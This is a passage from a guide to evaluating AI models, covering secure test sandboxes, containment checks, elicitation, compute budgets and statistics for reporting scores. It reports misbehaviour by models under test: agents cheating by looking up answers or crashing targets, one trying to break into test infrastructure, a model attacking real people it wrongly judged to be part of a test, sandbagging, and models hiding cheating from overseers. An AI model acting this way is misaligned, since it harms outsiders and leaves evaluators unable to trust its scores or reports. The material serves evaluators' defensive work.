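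In August AISI promised three changes. Staff would have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and new controls would limit where agents could connect. Live monitoring would flag or block actions outside the task. Designers would assume that a capable model might overstep, limit in advance what it could do, and check that every task could be solved by the intended route. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also argued for real-time oversight, warning that detection after the event would not be enough.

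AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes with the centre's support and could resume most of its evaluations. It called this the first phase of the work. Outsiders must rely mainly on AISI's own statement that the new controls are adequate, so the independent review it said it intended to arrange with METR is important.

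### Realism against containment

AISI left internet access open because real attackers can look up documentation and download tools. An agent that cannot do so may fail at tasks it would otherwise complete, and officials would then underestimate the danger. But an agent with an open connection might reach people who have not agreed to take part in the test.

An open connection also adds less realism than it seems to. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It had reasoned the same way in the original incident, when the people were real, so contact with the real world did not ensure that the model treated its targets as real. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked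 directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

The problem appeared again in simulation, so evaluators can study it without putting anyone at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues advise them to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a simulation is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being tested. Containment should not depend on who is right, and AISI (2026) concluded in October that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

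Capability tests can underestimate an agent when evaluators close the network, but evaluators can correct much of this. They can copy the tools and documentation the agent is likely to need onto a server inside the test environment, and check the logs to find out what is missing. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks, and in six of those failures the network blocked an ordinary software download. The evaluators add the software to the server and repeat the six tasks. If the agent now completes four of them, its score rises from 60 to 64 per cent without any risk to people outside the test.

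Evaluators will still be unable to measure some abilities, particularly those that involve live websites or real people. They can state this limitation in the report and recommend a wider safety margin, which is better than risking harm to strangers to get a more accurate score.

### Checks before testing an agent

Two sets of official guidance appeared after the incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) is mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests of cyber capability. A multiple-choice test such as KMMLU needs few of these precautions, because a model without tools can only return text. Before giving a model tools, a programme should be able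 to confirm the following points, which draw on both documents and on AISI's experience.

1. A named senior official has accepted the risks in writing, after staff have worked out how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and connection. The approval lapses when a more capable model arrives.
2. Someone has solved every task by the intended route, using the same prompt and environment that the agent will have.
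3. The agent can reach only the addresses on a short approved list, and all its traffic passes through a gateway that staff monitor.
4. The agent has only the files, tools and permissions that the task requires. Its passwords and access keys expire quickly, and staff can cancel them at once.
5. Each run starts on a fresh machine, and agents can communicate only through channels that the test requires.
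6. The prompt tells the agent what is out of bounds, and the containment would still hold if the agent ignored it. The Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.
7. Testers have tried to defeat the containment. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently. In July 2026 AISI used leading models to search its own research platform for them, but such a search needs containment too.
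8. A live monitor can stop a run automatically, and staff have practised a shutdown, including at night or at a weekend if tests run then. Monitoring can't replace the other controls, because AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports.
9. Staff know how to preserve the logs and whom to notify, including affected outsiders, the model's developer and the government. They also know who must verify the repaired containment before testing resumes.

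## Running the tests so that they measure what a model can do

Evaluators can get the wrong score even with a suitable benchmark and a secure platform. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scoring bug in one agent benchmark led to a 16 per cent underestimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that overly strict marking in another led to a 17 per cent underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Evaluators can also overestimate a model by adjusting the test until the model does well on it. They can prevent many of these mistakes by working in a fixed order.

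### The order of work

Evaluators start by writing a protocol that sets out the test items, prompts, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and scoring rules. They try the test on a few items, tune the set-up on a larger group, freeze every setting, and run the test once on items they have not looked at. Then they read the transcripts and rerun anything that a technical fault spoiled.

Tuning is part of elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows the ability a model has. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, lists common techniques, such as asking the model to break a task into steps, giving it a programming tool, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much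 as training with five to twenty times more computing power. Attackers can use them too, so a safety test that leaves them out may make a model look safer than it is.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the items into three separate sets so that tuning does not inflate the result. As a starting point, it suggests 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final run. With 200 items, a team might use 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final run. It would experiment by hand on the 4 items and read everything the model wrote, which might reveal that a length limit was cutting off its answers. It would then compare prompts and settings on the 146 items and record every change it tried, including those that did not help. Only the 50 unseen items would count towards the published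 score.

Suppose the team instead tunes on all 200 items and reports its best result. With any prompt, the model gets 100 items right, gets 40 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 60, so its expected score is 130, or 65 per cent. By luck alone, the best of 20 prompts will typically get about 137 items right, and the team will report 68.5 per cent. On new items of the same kind, that prompt would score about 65 per cent.

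The inflation can be worse if the team reads the failed items and adds advice aimed at them to the prompt. If the model then gets 20 of the 40 items it had always missed right, the score rises by 10 points, even though the advice may not help with any other question.

The three-way split leaves fewer items for the final run, and a score from 50 items is less precise than one from 200. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tuning items usually matters more than their share. The Korean ministry has only 100 private questions, so the usual split would leave 20 to 30 for the final run, too few for a reliable decision at its 85 per cent threshold. The ministry would do better to write another 40 questions for exploration and tuning, which would take about 20 hours, and keep all 100 existing questions for the final run.

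Before the full run, the team should record the model version, hosting company, code version and settings. It should also run a small batch to check that the software is saving full logs, because finding a fault after 10 items leaves far fewer to rerun than finding it after 10,000.

Some runs will fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, such as a crashed sandbox. METR (2024) calls these failures spurious and lets evaluators fix the cause and repeat the run. Evaluators should try to prevent real failures during tuning, but any that occur in the final run have to be counted, even if someone later thinks of a better prompt.

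A fair rerun includes every run that the fault affected, even the successful ones. Suppose a network fault disrupts 20 runs of a model that normally succeeds half the time, and 8 of the runs succeed anyway. If the team reruns only the 12 failures, about 6 will succeed, which makes about 14 successes out of 20, or 70 per cent. If it reruns all 20, about 10 will succeed, which matches the model's normal success rate.

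### How much computing to allow

Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and evaluators usually limit how many a model can use on each task. A model that fails after reaching the limit may lack the skill, or it may just have needed more tokens.

AISI and the testing company Irregular examined this problem in hacking tests in March 2026. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models needed the limit raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens to solve about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run at the highest limit cost about $10, so 70 tasks with five attempts each would cost around $3,500 per model. A national programme can afford this, though a small ministry might hesitate to spend that much.

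The token budget also affects how officials see the pace of progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, measures models by their 80 per cent time horizon. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. On hacking tasks, the best models tested had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

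The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) had said in May that the longest task in this group would take a person 12 hours. But the effect of the budget is clear from individual tasks too. No model completed the 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company network with a budget under 30 million tokens.

Larger budgets help much less on some other tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table shows the average gain from using a much larger budget than the usual published one, or than the top of the usual published range.

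| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks done by typed command) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
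| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25 per cent on them when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench's usual budget is small, but all six models had stopped improving within it. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

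The large gains warrant some caution, partly because the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. Models could also submit many answers to each question, and one correct answer earned full credit. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points without that feedback. People who ask a model a question usually don't know the answer and have to rely on one reply, so even the smaller gain may overstate the improvement in everyday use.

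An evaluator can check whether a token budget is large enough by recording how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task. If the model solved 50 tasks within 5 million tokens and 60 within 10 million, its score was still rising and the result is a lower limit. If it had already solved 59 within 5 million, a larger budget would probably add little.

Irregular has proposed another measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise again as more of the money goes to attempts that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful to a buyer estimating running costs. A safety evaluator should also test with larger budgets, because a well-funded attacker may be willing to pay more. Evaluators still lack a proven way to predict results at very large budgets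 from cheaper runs.

### Identical settings or the best for each model

The International Network says evaluators should always mark every model's answers in the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.

Suppose model A scores 70 per cent and model B 62 per cent with the same prompt, but A scores 72 and B 74 when each has a prompt tuned for it. If a ministry already has software with a fixed prompt, it should choose A. If its staff can write a new prompt for whichever model it buys, B scores slightly higher. A safety evaluator should also tune the set-up for each model, because an attacker would.

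A comparison can be unfair if one model gets more tuning than another, so a team should give each model the same number of tuning items, the same staff time and the same computing budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at equal budgets, over a wide range of budgets, because newer models often gain more from extra computing.

Setting the same low token limit for all models can be useful for measuring a trend, but not for estimating the most a new model can do. AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens when it tracked progress in hacking, although it knew the limit held the models back. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI wanted comparable results and found that, without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

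Models given equal token budgets can also differ greatly in price. On AISI's simulated network, the price gap between closed models and DeepSeek V4-Pro was roughly seventyfold. An evaluator interested in value for money should also compare models at equal cost.

### Cheating on the task

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators built it. The definition does not depend on whether the model meant to break a rule. An agent that finds the answer online because it misunderstands the rules makes the score just as misleading as an agent that ignores them.

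Hamin and Edelman searched past test transcripts at the American testing centre, CAISI. On Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, agents reached a solution by cheating in at least 0.3 per cent of runs, usually by looking up answers. On an internal test of known software flaws, the figure was at least 4.8 per cent, because some agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the flaw. At that rate, almost five points of a 30 per cent score would come from cheating.

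Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that all five models it checked sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests. Each model had 475 runs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which would be about 67 runs. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating affected its published scores.

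Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability, so AISI thinks the way developers train a model has a large influence on how often it cheats. In one run, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Signs that a model may have cheated include a correct answer after very few steps, a solution unlike the intended one, and success on hard tasks when it fails easy ones. Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI did so, models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning either.

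Evaluators can prevent much of this by removing answers and old file versions from the sandbox, protecting the scoring files and adding checks hidden from the agent. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre is moving its coding tests fully offline and will let agents in hacking tests install software but visit only approved websites.

The prompt should also state the rules accurately. CAISI once told agents not to look up any additional information about a software flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code legitimate. A model that obeyed the rule was at a disadvantage against one that ignored it. CAISI rewrote the rule and recommends marking a run as a failure if the agent breaks a stated rule.

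### Noticing the test

A model may behave differently when something in its instructions or surroundings suggests a test. The clearest sign that it suspects one is written reasoning that mentions an "evaluation" or a "scenario". The change in behaviour matters most in propensity tests, because good behaviour during an obvious test is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Capability scores are less affected if the model still tries its best.

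Small details can reveal to a model that it is being tested. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later. AISI reported that in its sandbox experiment of April 2026, the agent named the institute, inferred a staff member's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

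Evaluators can make a test harder to recognise by using neutral file names, adding realistic documents and removing traces of earlier tests. They can also measure the effect of a clue that reveals the test by running the same tasks with and without it. If an agent refuses 30 of 100 harmful requests when the file path contains "benchmark" and 18 when it does not, the word probably accounts for much of the 12-point difference. The evaluators should publish both figures and say how often the model mentioned being tested.

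### Underperforming on purpose

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, could make a dangerous model look harmless. It is sometimes visible in a model's reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer some physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would bring a penalty. Another sign is that a model scores well below a weaker model from the same family.

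AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a trial of ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. One team trained some models in a group to underperform, and another team tried to identify them. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, better prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but further training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the models' full performance. The same training sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that a model was deliberately underperforming.

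An evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do does not have to settle that question, because the higher score is the better estimate of its ability, whatever the reason for the lower one. The remedy requires fine-tuning access, which developers of closed models may refuse. It may also work less well on a model that learned to underperform in a different way from the models in the trial.

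There is little evidence so far that sandbagging has distorted public tests. AISI researchers looked for obvious signs of it in data from past tests and found none, according to *White Box Control at UK AISI*. They did find some signs that models were aware of being tested, and some soft refusals, in which a model stops working on a task without saying that it refuses. Evaluators should rule out refusals before they suspect sandbagging.

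### A badly served copy

Evaluators sometimes test a faulty copy of the model. The company that hosts it may have compressed it too heavily, reduced the amount of text it can read or introduced a software bug. An error in the template that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model can also lower its performance. The same things can go wrong when evaluators host a model themselves.

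The usual sign of a fault is a score well below the one published by the developer or another source. The network advises evaluators to make this comparison on the exploratory items, but 2 to 5 items will reveal only a large fault. A model that is working properly and normally gets 80 per cent of items right has an 18 per cent chance of getting two or fewer right out of four. It is safer to run a public benchmark with a known score first, using the developer's settings, and to repeat part of it if the host changes anything.

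A single setting can change a model's score considerably. K-EXAONE scored almost eight points lower on LG's safety test when it did not reason before answering. If a host switched reasoning off without telling its customers, scores might fall by a similar amount with no error message. The Korean ministry should also compare its compressed copy with the full-sized model, so that it can distinguish a fault from the drop in scores expected from compression.

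### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts can reveal flaws in the test itself. Kirgis and colleagues examined the 50 airline customer service tasks in τ-Bench and found that 25 were flawed, with ambiguous instructions, errors in the database or reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy. The 13 agents for which they had results solved an average of 20.8 per cent of the tasks on all five attempts. Without the flawed tasks, the average was 40.0 per cent.

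The researchers looked for faults partly among tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average score whether or not they are flawed. But they checked each task by hand, and the two averages imply that agents consistently solved only about 1.6 per cent of the flawed tasks, as one would expect if most had no fair solution.

Transcripts can also show differences between models that scores don't. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on the airline test, but customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from October 2025, says that models with similar pass rates on AISI's tests may also differ in how often they misreport their progress.

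A team should read some transcripts in full before deciding what to search for with software. Dubois and colleagues recommend a mixture of passes and failures, short and long runs, and tasks on which a model's results varied between attempts. Runs that stopped at a limit are also worth reading. Reading only the beginning and end of other transcripts lets a team cover more of them.

Software can then search the remaining transcripts. A simple scanner looks for phrases such as "command not found", which suggests a missing tool. Dubois and colleagues tried this on refusals in hacking tests, but models refused in too many different ways for a list of phrases to catch. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. Language-model scanners work better if they must explain their decisions and cite the relevant lines. CAISI also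 gives its scanners the intended solution and combines the verdicts of several models.

A scanner needs its own test against human judgement. In the refusal example, a researcher labelled 400 transcripts, and the scanner matched 99.0 per cent of the labels. The team then found a type of refusal that its definition had missed, changed the definition and tested the scanner on the same transcripts again. This improves the scanner, but the new result may overstate its accuracy, just as a benchmark score may after tuning on the same benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues advise checking the final version on transcripts that nobody used to develop it.

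High overall agreement can also mislead when the behaviour is rare, as accuracy did for the ministry's few ineligible proposals. Evaluators should therefore have people read a sample of the runs that the scanner did not flag, as well as the ones it did. AISI estimated how often its cheating monitor missed cases by testing it on examples that people had already found. This method cannot measure how often the monitor misses kinds of cheating that people have also overlooked, and AISI treats its figures as lower limits.

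### Awareness that a model does not voice

Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it. The network warns that a model may be aware of a test even if it does not say so. AISI's work on cheating supports this warning, since models often took prohibited actions without discussing them in their written reasoning. If a scanner finds no mention of testing in 1,000 transcripts, that shows only that the model did not write about it.

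Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by examining a model's internal activity with probes, small programs trained to recognise a particular state. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports very positive early results with probes for sandbagging, but the probes did worse on models that the researchers had trained to underperform. Probes for unvoiced awareness are also difficult because researchers need examples in which they know the model recognised the test and examples in which they know it did not.

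Evaluators can compare runs with and without an obvious clue that the model is being tested, without having to determine what the model believes. The comparison works only if the version without the clue is convincing as real use. If the model recognises both versions as tests, it may behave identically in each, and the evaluators will wrongly conclude that awareness made no difference. Records of real use would provide a better comparison, but none exist for a model that has not yet been released.

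## Analysing and reporting the scores

A test can run without a fault and still give a score several points too high or too low, because evaluators use only some of the questions they could have asked and a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Evaluators can calculate the likely size of this error, and they need to do so before they say that one model is better than another.

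### The standard error of a percentage

Suppose a model has a probability p of getting each item right, and each item scores 1 or 0. The average score is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above the average and a wrong one lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Adding up n independent items multiplies the variance by n, and dividing the total by n to get a proportion divides the variance by n². That leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is its square root:

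standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If model A gets 160 of 200 items right, its score is 80 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 74.5 to 85.5 per cent. If the evaluators repeated the test many times with new items of the same kind, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

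The formula works badly near 0 and 100 per cent. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets every item right, as if the evaluators could be certain it would never fail. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this problem. For a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, it gives a range of 74 to 89 per cent, the same range as in the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026).

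Model B gets 168 of the 200 items right, or 84 per cent, with a standard error of 2.6 points. For independent samples, the variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.83² + 2.59²), or 3.8 points. The 95 per cent interval around B's 4-point lead is plus or minus 7.5 points, so B could be anywhere from 3.5 points worse than A to 11.5 points better.

The number of items needed to detect a gap d with 80 per cent power, meaning that four out of five such tests would find it statistically significant, is roughly:

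n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)]/d²

Detecting a 4-point difference between these two models takes about 1,440 items each. With 200 items each, the power is only about 18 per cent, so the test would usually miss a real difference of that size. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed, so detecting a 2-point lead over model A would take about 6,000 items per model.

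Evaluators comparing two models should calculate the interval for the difference between their scores. People often check whether the models' separate intervals overlap instead, but this can hide a real difference. With 1,000 items each, A's interval would run from 77.5 to 82.5 per cent and B's from 81.7 to 86.3. These overlap, yet the interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 7.4 points and excludes zero.

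### Testing both models on the same items

The calculation so far treats A and B as if they had answered different questions. Evaluators usually give both models the same ones, and a hard question tends to defeat both. Comparing the models question by question, known as pairing, removes much of the variation that comes from difficulty. Suppose the 200 results break down like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
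|---|---|---|
| A right | 152 | 8 |
| A wrong | 16 | 24 |

B's lead comes entirely from the 24 questions on which the models differ. The evaluators score each question +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise. The average is 8/200, which is still 4 points, but the variance is 0.118 (24/200 − 0.04²), compared with 0.294 for independent samples. The standard error falls to 2.4 points, and the interval runs from −0.8 to 8.8.

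The evaluators still cannot say that B is better, but about 580 shared questions would now give them 80 per cent power. Pairing therefore reduces the number of questions needed by about 60 per cent.

The saving depends on how similarly the models respond to the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the general rule that the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, a measure of how far the scores rise and fall together. If A and B had disagreed on only 12 questions, with 10 going to B and 2 to A, the same 4-point lead would have an interval of 0.7 to 7.3 and would be statistically significant. Readers who see only the two percentages cannot tell these cases apart. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends publishing the correlation between the models' item scores, along with the average difference,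 its standard error and its interval.

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) compared all 1,653 pairs of 58 models, using paired and unpaired analyses of the same scores. The paired analysis found significant differences in 54 pairs, while the unpaired analysis found none. About 97 per cent of the comparisons remained unresolved even with the paired analysis, so using it does not remove the need for enough test items.

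Making many comparisons also raises the risk of a false alarm. Six models form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and each comparison had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 54 per cent, assuming independent comparisons. Holm's correction, available in the software package *evalci* (2026), reduces this risk. It ranks the comparisons by p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the models were equally good. To count as significant, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/15, the next below 0.05/14, and so on until one fails. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six open models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their order are reliable only if the analysis includes both pairing and a correction of this kind.

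The formulas also assume that items are independent. Suppose 200 questions come from 40 passages, five to a passage, and results within a passage have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and the 200 questions provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. Evaluators can account for this correlation by resampling whole passages when they calculate the interval.

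Many teams probably understate the uncertainty in their scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. If so, a published margin of plus or minus 4 points should be about 7 to 10 points.

### These questions, or all questions like them

The interval also depends on what the evaluators want the score to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind.

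Suppose a model always gets 150 of 200 questions right, always gets 30 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is 80 per cent, and the score from a single run can differ from this figure only because of luck on those 20 questions. For generalised accuracy, the evaluators must also allow for the possibility that they picked an unusually easy or hard set of questions.

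| Runs per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.2 points | ±5.5 points |
| 10 | ±0.7 points | ±5.1 points |

Ten times as much computing greatly improves the estimate for these 200 questions but barely improves the estimate for similar questions. An evaluator who wants to generalise beyond these 200 should spend the money on new questions instead.

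The standard-error formula in the first part of this section suits generalised accuracy, but according to NIST's *New Report*, it gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST also found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer could then truthfully claim that its model beat another on a benchmark, even though the result gives a buyer little reason to expect better performance elsewhere.

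Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method common in other fields. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds that an AI model answers a question correctly is the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The method treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population, so it can estimate performance on questions outside the benchmark.

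They tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite. The estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but the intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on assumptions that simpler methods do not need, so evaluators have to check that these assumptions fit the data.

The difficulty estimates are useful in their own right. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The writers may have misjudged the difficulty, or the questions that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for models.

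The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Some of the models averaged about 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Results on the table task were more consistent when the same question was repeated, but varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore be more useful on the fallacies task, and extra questions on the table task.

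The Korean ministry wants to know how its model will handle future proposals, so it needs to estimate generalised accuracy. With 100 private questions and one run of each, a model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent has about a 13 per cent chance of reaching the 85 per cent threshold, and a model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent has about a 4 per cent chance of falling short. These risks are acceptable for a six-month pilot in which officers check the answers, but they would be too high for a system that rejected applicants by itself.

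### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model that averages 90 per cent might always fail the same tenth of the tasks, or it might fail each task one time in ten. Over four attempts at each task, the first kind of model would succeed every time on 90 per cent of the tasks, and the second on only about 66 per cent. The first is easier to manage because staff can learn which tasks not to give it.

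Evaluators use two measures to describe this difference. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a model gets c of n attempts right, evaluators estimate pass^k by dividing the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c right ones by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With five right answers out of six, the estimated pass@4 is 100 per cent because any four attempts include a right answer. The estimated pass^4 is 33 per cent because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts contain no wrong answer.

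*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used both measures on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with four close variants of one task. The researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try but averaged 86 per cent on the strictest measure, which requires four right answers to each of the four variants. The results for four of the 18 models show how much the gaps in the ranking can widen.

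| Model | One attempt | At least one of 16 attempts | All 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The 6.6-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on a single attempt grows to 29.4 points when every attempt must succeed. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8 per cent chance of success on each attempt, it would answer a question correctly on all 16 attempts only about 70 per cent of the time. Its actual result was much higher, so its errors were concentrated in a few questions.

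These figures probably overstate how unreliable the models are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering the original question in each family correctly 90.8 per cent of the time. The scores count refusals as failures, though a buyer might reasonably treat a refusal as less serious than a confident wrong answer. Counting refusals this way lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on the strictest measure by 4.4 points.

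Agents are inconsistent too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests in which 14 models ran each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily among models released from early 2024 to late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. The Princeton researchers point out that an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as equal failures. They want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average.

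The right measure depends on how people will use the system. For a chemist who asks for ten ideas and checks them all, one good idea may be enough, so pass@10 is suitable. For a payments office that runs a model unattended, pass^k is more informative. A safety evaluator who expects attackers to keep trying should use pass@k, because the attackers may need only one harmful success.

### No failures in 300 trials

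Rare harms need a different calculation. If a model gives dangerous advice at a rate p, the chance that it never does so in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the evaluators cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence. For 300 trials:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a model has no failures in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit). At that rate, a service that handles 50,000 similar requests a year would have about 500 failures. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate limit, so about 3,000 trials without a failure are needed to bring it down to one in 1,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

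The trials must be independent. If evaluators run 30 prompts ten times each and the model responds to each prompt the same way every time, they have only 30 useful trials, and the limit is about 9.5 per cent. The trials must also resemble the requests that the model will receive. A limit based on ordinary users' questions does not apply to an attacker who searches for a wording that works.

The upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is higher still if the model judge misses some of them. If a judge misses one in five harmful answers and flags none in a sample of 300 answers, the evaluators can rule out only rates above about 1.25 per cent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a method by Feng and colleagues that allows for such errors when an evaluator certifies that a failure rate is below a set tolerance.

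### Checking a model judge against people

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should compare a model judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample. The human graders should use the same rubric as the judge and not see its marks. It helps to have two people mark each answer, because a judge cannot be expected to agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

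Suppose a judge marks 2,000 answers and passes 84 per cent. People mark a random sample of 200 of them.

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 152 | 16 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 28 |

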